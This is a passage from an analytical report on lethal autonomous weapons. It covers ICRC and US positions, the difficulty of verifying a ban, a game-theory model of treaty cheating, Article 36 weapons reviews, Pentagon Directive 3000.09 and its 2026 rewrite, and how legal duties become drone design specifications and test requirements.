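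The ICRC replies that machines cannot tell which people the law protects. It is unlawful to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to fire. Governments disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to talk. A civilian's protection can also depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them stays protected, while someone who steals them for the enemy loses protection for as long as they take part. The ICRC warns that an army using such drones in large numbers might in effect be fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors, which the law forbids.

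An artillery shell cannot recognize surrender either, so the comparison still somewhat favors the drone. The claim that machines could never read signs of surrender has also weakened. In a 2021 paper, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's clinic described robots that people must program in advance, whereas current AI models interpret gestures and scenes that no programmer anticipated. The humanitarian case for weapons that target people remains a hypothesis until good trials test whether a small drone could recognize surrender through smoke, against soldiers who fake it.

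### The software update

Verifying a ban would be hard because the forbidden feature is software. Two drones could have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead, but one sends its picture to an operator and waits for approval, while the other dives as soon as its classifier is confident enough. The difference may be a single setting. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they could look at both drones without seeing that difference. An army could also comply with a treaty for years and then quickly break it with a software update.

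ICRAC tried to solve this in 2013 with a scheme that Groves describes. For every use of a weapon that might be autonomous, the state would record the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. The operator and the commander would each carry a physical key with an encrypted identity code, without which the weapon would not work. Each use of force would get a unique identifier and a time stamp in a record that nobody could alter unnoticed. A treaty organization would download the records during inspections and keep them. Groves thought it absurd to expect the American military to agree to this.

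He was probably right about the politics, but the objection is more about political willingness than technology. The United States argues that automatic logs of a weapon's operation would help investigators, so it already sees the value of much of the raw data, but it would not want foreigners to read it.

Logs also have a technical limit, since inspectors can use them to confirm that an operator approved every listed strike but not that the list is complete. Inspectors could check the installed software without reading its source code by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with that of the version the state had declared. The check would cover only the drones they inspected, and only as of that day.

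Some of the ICRC's other rules are easier to check from physical evidence. A drone's fuel limits how long it can search, a warhead that scatters fragments to kill people differs from one that pierces armor, and armies collect and study the wreckage of enemy drones. States have also accepted weapons bans without inspectors, including the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

The same update would also defeat an engineering standard. If it changes how the drone selects targets, officials can learn little about the new version from trials of the old one, and the ICRC holds that such a change calls for a new weapons review. Other governments could not tell whether the review took place. To check that a rival's drone misidentifies no more than one vehicle in twenty, they would need its software, its test data and a description of the trials, all of which states guard more closely than the number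 of drones they own. To check compliance with the prohibition on targeting people, they would need to know only whether a drone attacked a person without an operator's approval.

A ministry can, however, inspect its own contractors and rerun its own tests, so standards are much easier to verify at home than abroad. The difficulty of verifying rules abroad therefore supports national rules over international ones of any kind. Groves was consistent on this point, urging the United States to oppose any protocol that would "ban or regulate" its autonomous weapons, which would include an international standard.

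### The fear of cheating

Supporters of standards also argue that if nobody can verify a ban, ruthless governments will cheat and only law-abiding ones will give up their weapons. The ICRC accepts part of this. It says anti-personnel mines have survived partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do, and it attributes the lack of progress on nuclear disarmament to the same reluctance.

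A simple game shows when the fear is justified. Two states, A and B, have signed a ban, and each secretly decides whether to comply or cheat. The numbers are invented and show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both prefer a world without the weapons (3 each) to one in which both have them (1 each). But if nobody can detect cheating, A does better by cheating whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

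Let *d* be the chance that others discover a state's cheating, and suppose that discovery lowers the cheat's payoff by 4 through sanctions and lost allies. Assume that a state suffers this loss only if its rival was complying, since a government that cheats can hardly lead the punishment of another. Cheating on a complying rival then has an average payoff of 5 − 4*d*, while complying has a payoff of 3, so complying is better if *d* is above one half.

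A state also has to guess what its rival will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival complies, then complying is worth 3*q*, and cheating is worth *q*(5 − 4*d*) + (1 − *q*). Complying pays if *q* is greater than 1/(4*d* − 1), provided that *d* is more than one half:

| Chance that others detect cheating | How likely the rival must be to comply |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | No level of trust is enough |
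| 75% | More than 50% |
| 100% | More than 33% |

Because autonomy is hidden in software, the chance of detecting a violation may well fall below one half, in which case the fear of cheating is justified. But the result also depends on the other numbers, and two of them are open to challenge.

The value of 0 for a state that complies while its rival cheats may be too low, because that state would not be defenseless. Under the ICRC's rules, it could keep its crewed aircraft, its operator-guided drones and, at least away from civilians, automatic guns against incoming drones. It could also respond quickly by turning its supervised drones into unsupervised ones with a single update. If these options raised the value from 0 to 0.8, then at a 75% chance of detection, complying would be worthwhile if the state thought its rival was at least about 17% likely to comply, down from 50%. So the ease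 of updating that makes cheating hard to detect also makes being cheated less harmful. This holds only if the honest state has already developed and tested the software, which a ban on fielding would allow but a ban on development would not.

The other assumption is that both states prefer a world without the weapons. A government that expects to win the race, or that believes autonomy spares civilians, may prefer a world in which everyone has them. That government would not want a ban even if detection were perfect. An official who makes both the humanitarian argument and the cheating argument should therefore say whether good verification would change the government's position, because if it would not, the disagreement is about the weapons themselves.

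States can cheat on standards too, by skipping the trials and fielding a drone a year earlier. The temptation is smaller than under a ban, because a state that complies still gets the same drone in the end. An army also has selfish reasons to test, since an unreliable drone may attack its own troops. Armies will therefore meet part of a standard without any treaty, which is another advantage over a ban. That self-interest protects enemy civilians much less. The Pentagon's policy aims to prevent accidental attacks on civilians as well as on friendly forces, but a government that cared only about its own soldiers could limit its policy to preventing attacks on friendly forces.

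The ICRC responds to the fear of cheating by arguing for an early ban. It considers the most successful bans to be those that states agreed to before anyone used the weapon in battle, such as the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the protocol on blinding lasers, because nobody had to disarm first. Groves replies that preemptive bans are very rare and that the laser protocol is narrow, since it permits blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally. A ban on weapons that target people would be similarly narrow.

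There may be little time left for an early ban. In August, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" with machines that target humans, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Once several armies depend on such weapons, a ban will require them to give something up, and fears of cheating will be much harder to allay.

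### Freedom to develop

The United States asks governments not to judge emerging weapons hastily and wants to encourage innovation in more precise ones. Groves urged Congress to fund research into autonomous weapons because nobody had yet fully explored what they could do. The best version of this argument is that finding out whether autonomous weapons could one day spare civilians requires building and testing them, so a ban on development would prevent the tests that could justify lifting it.

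The ICRC answers that past prohibitions did not ban related technology. States banned blinding lasers, but armies still use lasers against equipment, and many states that banned anti-personnel mines kept anti-vehicle mines. By the same reasoning, a ban on drones that target people would still let companies work on navigation, machine vision and defenses against missiles.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic worry more about the consequences of leaving states free to develop these weapons. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce than nuclear weapons, so designs that one army pays for may soon reach terrorist groups. They also quote Pakistan's warning that states that risk few of their own soldiers will go to war more readily. The United States calls it premature to conclude that the weapons will cause escalation, and argues that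 a government that loses an unmanned aircraft feels less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a crew. Both predictions are plausible, but neither side has much evidence.

Standards also restrict freedom. The Pentagon, for example, requires two rounds of senior approval. A company that wants only freedom should oppose demanding tests as well as bans, so the argument from freedom does not favor standards over a ban. The argument does have force for research, because the ICRC wants its prohibitions to cover development as well as use. A treaty that forbade only deployment would keep most of the protection while letting laboratories continue to gather evidence.

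### Who answers for a mistake

Critics of autonomous weapons have two objections that go beyond the six arguments. One is that the weapons would create what Human Rights Watch and its Harvard co-authors call an accountability gap. They argue that it would be difficult to convict a commander for something a weapon did if the commander could neither predict nor control it. Victims who sued the programmer or the manufacturer would face legal and practical obstacles, and nobody can punish the machine.

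The United States denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons, and individuals remain responsible for their own violations. The United States also argues that automatic logs could make accountability easier.

Suppose a drone destroys a bus. If the commander launched it without understanding how it would behave, then under the ICRC's reading of the law the launch is already unlawful, equivalent to firing blind, and there is no accountability gap. If the commander had sound test results, planned carefully and was unlucky, no crime has taken place, just as when a pilot makes an honest mistake. The difficult cases fall between these two. For example, a designer might choose a poor set of training images, a test officer might leave out buses, a procurement official might accept a known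 error rate, and the commander might trust them all. Each decision would be small and defensible, and the log would record what the drone did but not who was at fault.

In that case, state responsibility may provide compensation but not a defendant. Standards can reduce this part of the problem by requiring a named official to sign for the training data, the test plan and the accepted error rate. The accountability objection therefore supports stricter standards at least as much as it supports a ban.

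### Whether a machine should decide to kill

The other objection would hold even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warned in 2013 that removing people from the decision to kill might remove humanity from it as well. The philosopher Peter Asaro, a founder of ICRAC, argues that human dignity depends on who makes that decision and how, whatever the outcome. He holds that whoever decides must recognize the target as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means, and reflect on whether the killing is justified, and a drone that matches a heat signature to a profile does none of these things.

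Human Rights Watch and its co-authors add the risk of bias. If the training data represent some groups badly, the drone will misidentify people from those groups more often. Engineers can measure these errors and correct some of them, so standards can address this problem, unlike Asaro's objection, which no test result could resolve.

Defenders of the weapons reply that war has never met Asaro's conditions. A gunner who fires at a map reference twenty kilometers away does not reflect on each person there. The United States adds that a commander, not the drone, decides to attack, and that if a new technology protects civilians, developing it is likely to be more ethical than not developing it. The comparison with the gunner is a good one, but the gunner chooses a place and a moment and knows that people there will die. The commander of a hunting drone decides that some soldiers in an area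 may die over the next two hours, and software picks which ones. Whether that difference justifies a ban is a moral question on which people who agree about the facts can disagree.

If autonomous drones turned out to kill fewer bystanders than artillery, banning them to protect soldiers' dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. Few supporters of the ban openly accept this tradeoff. They usually argue that the drones will not be more accurate, so the dispute again depends on evidence about accuracy.

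The ICRC gives legal and ethical reasons for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, though its legal paper does not cover ethics or accountability. The legal reason is strong now because no government has shown that a drone can recognize a soldier who is trying to surrender. If a government ever shows this, the prohibition will depend mainly on the ethical reason.

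## How a state reviews a new weapon

States that prefer standards to a ban depend on the weapons review, a government's internal check on its own weapons. If a government claimed that its drones could recognize a surrendering soldier, for example, its own lawyers would be among the first people with a duty to question the claim. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, traces the idea of weapons reviews to the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets. The governments that wrote Additional Protocol I in 1977 made such reviews a general duty in Article 36.

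### The duty to review

Article 36 applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new way of waging war. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other rule of international law binding on that state. The drafters left the key terms undefined, and lawyers still disagree about what they mean.

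The ICRC (2016) reads the four stages broadly, from the first concept through prototypes to the purchase of a finished product. A state that buys a ready-made attack drone must therefore review it, just as the state that designed it must. The buyer cannot simply adopt the seller's conclusion, because the two states may have joined different treaties.

Changes to an existing weapon can also call for a review. In its statement to the Geneva experts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States recommended that lawyers examine modifications for legal problems, along with new uses of an old weapon that differ significantly from those earlier reviewers had in mind.

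According to Buchan, the United States and Israel are the only states outside the protocol known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a duty. The ICRC holds that every state must conduct reviews, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees that this obligation implies a review before fielding, but a narrower one than Article 36 requires, since it need not start during development or cover law other than the law of war.

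Few of the states with this duty appear to carry it out. In 2016, when 174 states had ratified the protocol, the ICRC said that 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews and that many others relied on manufacturers. That count includes the United States, which is not a party. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20. The true number may be higher, because a state can review its weapons without telling anyone.

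Few states publish anything about how they review new weapons. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their answers to a questionnaire. It covers who conducts the reviews, how each state interprets Article 36 and what methods it uses. The nine states are Britain, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, the United States and New Zealand. No state is known to publish the findings of its reviews routinely.

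### From the evidence to the verdict

If a defense ministry wants to buy a drone that searches an area for armored vehicles and attacks the ones it finds, Article 36 lets the state choose who reviews it. Some states have standing committees, while others could convene one when needed or give the job to a single official. Buchan thinks that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review an AI system.

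The reviewers need legal expertise and a good enough grasp of the technology to question the engineers. For a rifle bullet, they would mostly read ballistics and medical studies. For the drone they also need its specification, the results of trials and simulations, and an account of how the developers trained its software. They then have three questions to answer:

1. **Has the state accepted a rule that bans the weapon outright?** A drone that attacks vehicles would usually pass. If it could also land beside a road and explode when a person came near, a party to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines would have to ask whether it was buying a mine.
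2. **Is the weapon unlawful by its nature?** It would be if it caused unnecessary suffering, or if nobody could direct it at a military target. Nearly any working drone passes this test, because it could attack tanks in an empty desert.
3. **In which circumstances would using it be unlawful?** If the drone mistakes tractors for armored vehicles, attacks over farmland at harvest time may be unlawful even though attacks in the desert are not.

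Most of the work on an autonomous weapon concerns the third question. The reviewers can approve the drone without conditions, reject it, or approve it with limits on its targets and on where and when soldiers may use it. They can also ask for more trials or a redesign. The American statement recommends that lawyers join the process early and go beyond judging whether the weapon is lawful by advising developers on ways to reduce harm to civilians.

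An approved weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack, so the reviewers' conditions are useful only if they reach the people who launch the drone. Buchan sees passing on these conditions as a main purpose of reviewing AI, since a review can also teach commanders how to use the system lawfully.

### The Pentagon's second review

American weapons go through a legal review of this kind, in which lawyers decide whether US forces could use the weapon lawfully. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, who decide whether the weapon's design, testing and intended use are good enough.

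The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires them to approve a weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the plans. They must verify, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment
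- the weapon keeps to the time and area its users intend, and otherwise stops or asks an operator
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone and anything that is not a target
- the program has adequate plans for testing, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before the military fields a weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research in the review. The program must show the officials that it has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. It must also have training in place, a way to monitor changes in the weapon's use and surroundings, and a completed legal review.

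Early research needs no senior approval. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that this exemption covered laboratory work and field experiments, the stage that even advanced programs such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft had then reached. But a prototype drone still needs the second approval before it is used in operations, because the directive defines fielding as any operational use, regardless of how the weapon reached that point.

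The exemptions depend on who chooses the target, what the target is and whether anyone can intervene. Some examples show where the boundaries fall:

| Weapon | Senior approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed warship, with a sailor able to stop it | Exempt | It defends people on board by firing at objects, under supervision |
| Drone that can attack only the tank formation an operator picked | Exempt | A person chose the target, so the Pentagon calls the drone semi-autonomous |
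| The same drone with an extra mode for finding any tank in an area | Needed twice | A type of tank is too general to count as a target the operator chose |
| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Needed twice | The exemption for defensive weapons covers only objects |
| Microwave device that disables vehicles' electronics on its own | Exempt | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
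| Minefield | Not covered | The directive excludes mines |

An exempt weapon must still pass a legal review and the usual tests, and officials must document the reason for the exemption. Under the directive, a contractor who installs an autonomous search mode on a drone needs senior approval even if soldiers are told to leave it switched off, unless officials have already approved such a mode.

### Waivers and the missing refusals

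The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Only the vice chairman and the three under secretaries, who would otherwise conduct the review, may request a waiver, so a general who wants a drone quickly has to persuade one of them first.

Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to announce it. But the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. A drone needed urgently would still need a lawyer's approval, but it could reach soldiers without senior officials judging whether it was good enough.

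No public record shows a review stopping or changing an autonomous weapon, in the United States or elsewhere. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created its senior review, a spokesperson reportedly said the department had not yet had to put any weapon through it. This is partly because the review exempts older defensive systems and any drone whose targets a person picks.

The review may also have discouraged people from proposing weapons. According to Lawfare, some department leaders saw it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, and the 2023 revision was meant to clear up the confusion. If a program manager drops the autonomous mode to avoid two rounds of senior approval, the review has changed the weapon without a recorded refusal. Legal reviews can have the same effect when a lawyer raises a problem early and the engineers fix it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell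 whether the lack of refusals means that reviews are weak, that they work early, or that they have had little to review.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave it 90 days, until September 3, and required yearly reviews of the policy because AI is changing so fast. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the order worried congressional Democrats, who suspected the administration of wanting to undermine safety protocols and human input.

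NOTUS also wrote that the directive did not cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is partly right. The 2023 version requires rigorous trials of AI, but it sets no pass marks itself and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Whether the rewrite weakens the policy will depend largely on these details. The Senate committee's bill would limit the Pentagon's freedom over them by putting some of the rules into law.

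The rewrite has also reopened the question of what counts as an autonomous weapon, which determines which programs need senior approval. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials still think of the drone as the weapon, but that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them will soon make the important decisions. CSIS wants the definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without an operator. Tan argued in July for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

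The Pentagon's definition may already cover such software if read literally, since it refers to what a system does. But suppose one contractor sells software that chooses targets and another sells a drone that flies to whatever coordinates it receives. Each company could argue that its product does not both select and engage targets, and the senior officials might never review the combination. CSIS's wording would make that argument harder. It would also create more work for reviewers, because a change to software that directs hundreds of kinds of drone could affect how all of them attack.

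CSIS wants American forces to experiment with autonomy sooner, and the Pentagon is reorganizing to do so. Late in 2025 it set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion. In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A November memo is meant to reform the slow approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent, 2026). Many of those weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, as long as a person supervises them and they defend a base, ship or vehicle.

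Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, but it is still mostly a plan. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by January 7 and reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Setting up the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

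Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon plans to consult Congress about its powers to buy equipment. This matters for reviews because the 2023 directive assigns the legal review, and the duty to submit weapons for senior approval, to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. Other commands mainly have to use weapons in the ways senior officials approved. If the command both buys drones and fights with them, the directive would need to give it the review and submission duties too, or it would be unclear who reviews its purchases.

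### When the software changes after approval

An artillery shell stays the same in storage after it passes review, but a drone's software may change every few weeks, and the reviewers examined only one version.

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Engineers must test smaller changes to make sure critical safety features still work. If a company retrains its drone to recognize the same tanks under new camouflage, tests may be enough. If it retrains the drone to attack pickup trucks, the targets have changed and the weapon should go back to the officials.

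When an update falls between these examples, the office that wants it is the first to decide what "substantially" means, because the working group that supports the senior officials gives advice on request. The directive requires a written justification when officials declare a weapon exempt, but not when an office decides that an update is minor.

Twenty updates that each look trivial beside the previous version may together produce a different weapon, so the directive is right to use the version officials approved as the baseline. This works only if somebody keeps that version and its test results and checks each update against them.

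Frequent software updates make review harder. The directive also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behavior, so the Pentagon needs these updates for safety as well as performance. If a supplier sends an update every two weeks and a full review takes 60 days, the supplier will have released four newer versions by the time reviewers approve one. The army can then keep using the approved version while the enemy adapts to it, or use versions that nobody has fully reviewed.

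Reviewers could instead approve a range of updates in advance, such as any retraining that keeps the same target list and passes a fixed set of trials. That would suit routine changes, but reviewers would be approving a procedure, and any weakness in the trials would affect every later version. Governments have not agreed on an answer, as the American and French delegates acknowledged in Geneva in September.

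### Behavior the reviewers cannot see

The evidence for an AI system is also harder to interpret. A bullet does much the same damage in any country, so reviewers can learn most of what they need from laboratory tests. A drone that recognizes tanks reliably in a dry, open landscape may do worse in snow, in a town, or among farm machinery that was missing from its training data. Reviewers cannot test such a system in every situation covered by the words "some or all circumstances" in Article 36.

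Buchan adds that developers cannot always explain why a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern image recognition, behaves as it does. If engineers knew why the drone confused a tractor with a tank, they could predict where it would happen again. Without an explanation, reviewers can rely on the trial results only in similar conditions. The sensible response is to approve the drone only for the terrain, weather and targets that the trials covered, even if the army wanted it for every front.

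SIPRI (2015) concluded that weapons with autonomous features need complex procedures to measure their performance and the risk of losing control of them, and that the cost of these procedures gives states a strong reason to cooperate. Smaller countries that buy their drones abroad have the most to gain from cooperating.

These buyers may also not get the details they need. Reviewers may have to question the manufacturer, as Buchan notes, but a company can treat its training data as a trade secret, and the government that licenses the export may withhold the test results. A buyer could then have only a brochure and a demonstration flight, which are not enough to decide when an attack would be unlawful. Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that the Pentagon's staff can audit. A ministry can demand the same in its contracts if it is an important enough customer.

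### Secrecy and self-judgment

Supporters of national reviews argue that the reviewers have access to the weapon, the tests and the engineers, and can join the project while the design is still easy to change. Secrecy helps because engineers will speak more openly about faults if their answers stay inside the ministry. Publishing the conditions attached to an approval could also help an enemy, for example by revealing that a drone is not approved for use in fog.

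A government also has its own reasons to review weapons carefully. The UK government (2016) says its reviews assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful.

The objection to these reviews is that the government that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful, usually in secret, so the public cannot tell a thorough review from a formality. Even honest lawyers may feel pressure to approve a drone that a general has already promised to the troops. A review also applies only the law as it stands. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers as weapons against people would be lawful. Seven years later, states banned lasers built to blind. Even with careful national reviews, states still need to decide whether the law should change.

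The most modest proposal is for states to exchange review methods. In 2015 Britain hosted a forum where states and defense companies compared how they conduct reviews, and planned another for the following year. The ICRC has pressed states to share their procedures but not necessarily their results. In 2020 the United States went a little further, suggesting that states share good practices or, where appropriate, legal reviews of particular weapons, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reported that several governments hoped such exchanges would lead to common standards.

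Other proposals would let outsiders judge the reviews. The same group and Harvard Law School's clinic studied how other fields regulate dangerous products. They suggest publishing some results, reopening a review automatically when new evidence of harm appears, involving independent bodies in enforcement, and making clear which politicians answer for the outcome. Reopening reviews would suit software that keeps changing, and it doesn't require giving other countries access to the weapon. Independent enforcement is harder, since few governments would show a rival's experts how their drones choose targets. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could see that material, though other countries would still have to trust the committee.

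Governments could start by publishing how many weapons they reviewed in a year, how many they rejected or approved with conditions, and how many reviews they waived. An enemy would learn almost nothing about any particular drone from these figures. If the Pentagon published them, the public would know how often officials use the waiver and whether a weapon has ever failed the senior review.

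## How legal rules become design requirements and tests

If reviewers approve a drone "for use only against armored vehicles", engineers still have to decide which shapes count as armored vehicles, what confidence level the software must reach before the drone attacks, and what the drone does below that level. Compliance by design consists largely of decisions like these, and engineers make many of them years before a commander launches the weapon. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions affect the outcome.

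### From distinction to a specification

Additional Protocol I breaks the rule of distinction into several duties. Attackers may strike only military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether something normally civilian, such as a house, has a military use, they must presume that it doesn't. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

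An engineering team could turn these duties into requirements for a drone that hunts armored vehicles. The numbers here are invented:

| Legal duty of the attacker | Requirement for the drone |
|---|---|
| Strike only military objectives | It attacks only the types of tank and armored carrier on a fixed list |
| Know enough at launch about the strikes that may follow | It searches a box of 4 by 5 kilometers for at most 40 minutes |
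| In case of doubt, do not attack | It ignores any vehicle that its classifier scores below 0.95 |
| Call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian | An operator can stop the dive until three seconds before impact |
| Keep the weapon's effects limited if something fails | It disarms itself and lands if it loses its position or its time runs out |
| Investigate possible violations | It records the image, score, position, time and software version for every decision |

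The target list covers only part of the legal definition of a military objective. A tank is a military objective by nature, so engineers can describe it by its shape and heat. A farmhouse becomes one through use, when soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when they leave, which an overhead camera may not show. A cautious list therefore leaves out some targets that the law allows.

The search box and the time limit are the easiest requirements to meet, since the drone needs only a clock and its position. But enemies often jam or fake satellite navigation signals. A drone using a false position could fly over the wrong village while calculating that it was still inside its box, so the specification should require a second way of finding its position, such as comparing the ground with a stored map.

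A classifier's score often differs from the actual probability that its answer is correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially about images unlike those in their training data, so among vehicles given a score of 0.95 for being a tank, only 80 in 100 may be tanks. Engineers can check this match between scores and outcomes, called calibration, by collecting the cases that scored about 0.95 and counting how many were tanks. The result holds only for images like the ones they used.

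The abort button depends on a radio link that the enemy may jam, so the designers have to choose what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it continues its attack, nobody can stop it while the link is jammed. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat the whole fleet with a jammer. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS allowed either design, because it called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself. States have imposed similar requirements on some landmines since 1996.

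Logs have a practical problem too, because an attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes. Investigators would have these logs only if the drone sent its last images and scores before impact, over a link that the enemy may be jamming. If the link is down, a second drone could film the strike.

Most of this list dates back to at least 2015. That year, in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed limiting how long and over what area such weapons operate, designing them to target only military hardware, and testing them in realistic conditions. The 2025 draft added that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, including by learning during the mission, a requirement that reflects newer software.

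### Why proportionality resists translation

Proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Engineers can estimate the harm fairly well. Military planners already work out how far a warhead's fragments travel, what nearby buildings are made of and how many people are likely to be inside at a given hour.

Military advantage is much harder to put into software. Suppose the drone finds a tank beside a house where a family is sheltering. If the tank is broken down and the front has moved on, destroying it brings little advantage. If it is about to fire on a bridge that a brigade has to cross that morning, destroying it may bring a great deal. The drone's camera would see the same tank and house in both cases. The difference lies in the commander's plan, what other units are doing, and reports that arrived after launch.

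Even a drone with access to all this information would need a rule for how many civilian lives a given military gain can justify, and the law doesn't provide one. Courts ask what a reasonably well-informed commander would have expected, and two reasonable commanders can disagree.

Armies already use numbers in decisions about civilian harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officers had to send a planned strike to Washington for approval if they expected it to kill more than about 30 civilians. This threshold determined who had to judge the strike, but a strike expected to kill five civilians could still be unlawful if it offered no military advantage.

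Designers can use numbers for drones in a similar way. A commander could decide before launch that, for this mission, no tank is worth a civilian life, and set the drone to break off if it detects anyone within 50 meters of the target on foot who might be a civilian. The commander has then made the legal judgment, and the software measures a distance. This works best when the limit is strict and applies for a short time. If the limit allows some civilian deaths, the commander has weighed them against the military advantage of destroying targets that nobody has yet found, and a ceasefire an hour later could remove that advantage.

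Other parts of the law are hard to turn into design requirements for related reasons. The duty to take "feasible" precautions depends on what else the army could have done, and a person's protection can depend on their intentions. Compliance by design can keep a weapon within the conditions that a commander considered, but someone still has to decide whether an attack under those conditions is lawful.

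### Checking the specification and the weapon

Engineers use verification to check whether a system meets its specification, and validation to check whether a system built to that specification is right for the job. Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, which includes trials that measure how the weapon performs in realistic conditions.

Suppose the specification requires the classifier to recognize 95% of armored vehicles in a set of 10,000 test images. A drone that recognizes 96% passes verification. If the images include no tractors, the specification is poor, and the drone may fail validation even though every engineer did what the contract required.

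The Pentagon runs two main kinds of weapons tests. Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults while they build the weapon. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, including against an opposing force that tries to defeat it. The United States told the UN in 2024 that autonomous weapons must work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", so testing them only on static targets would not be enough.

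The requirements in the drone's specification need different amounts of testing. The time limit takes only a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such code always does what it should. They can't do this for the classifier, because nobody can define mathematically what every tractor looks like. Engineers therefore have to rely on statistical testing for the rule that matters most to the farmer.

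### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army wants to show that the drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of flying *n* times without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a drone that fails once in 1,000 flights on average, that chance falls to 5% after 2,995 flights. So if the army flies about 3,000 times without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other low failure rates, the number of failure-free flights needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the rate.

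| Failure rate the army wants to rule out | Flights needed with no failure | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Three thousand test flights are practical for a small drone. The testers can leave out the explosive, let the software choose its targets and reuse the aircraft, so at 20 flights a day they would need 150 days. They could not practically repeat this with a large missile that can be fired only once, so they would have to rely mostly on simulation. A simulated tractor is a useful test only to the extent that the simulator models mud, shadow and smoke accurately.

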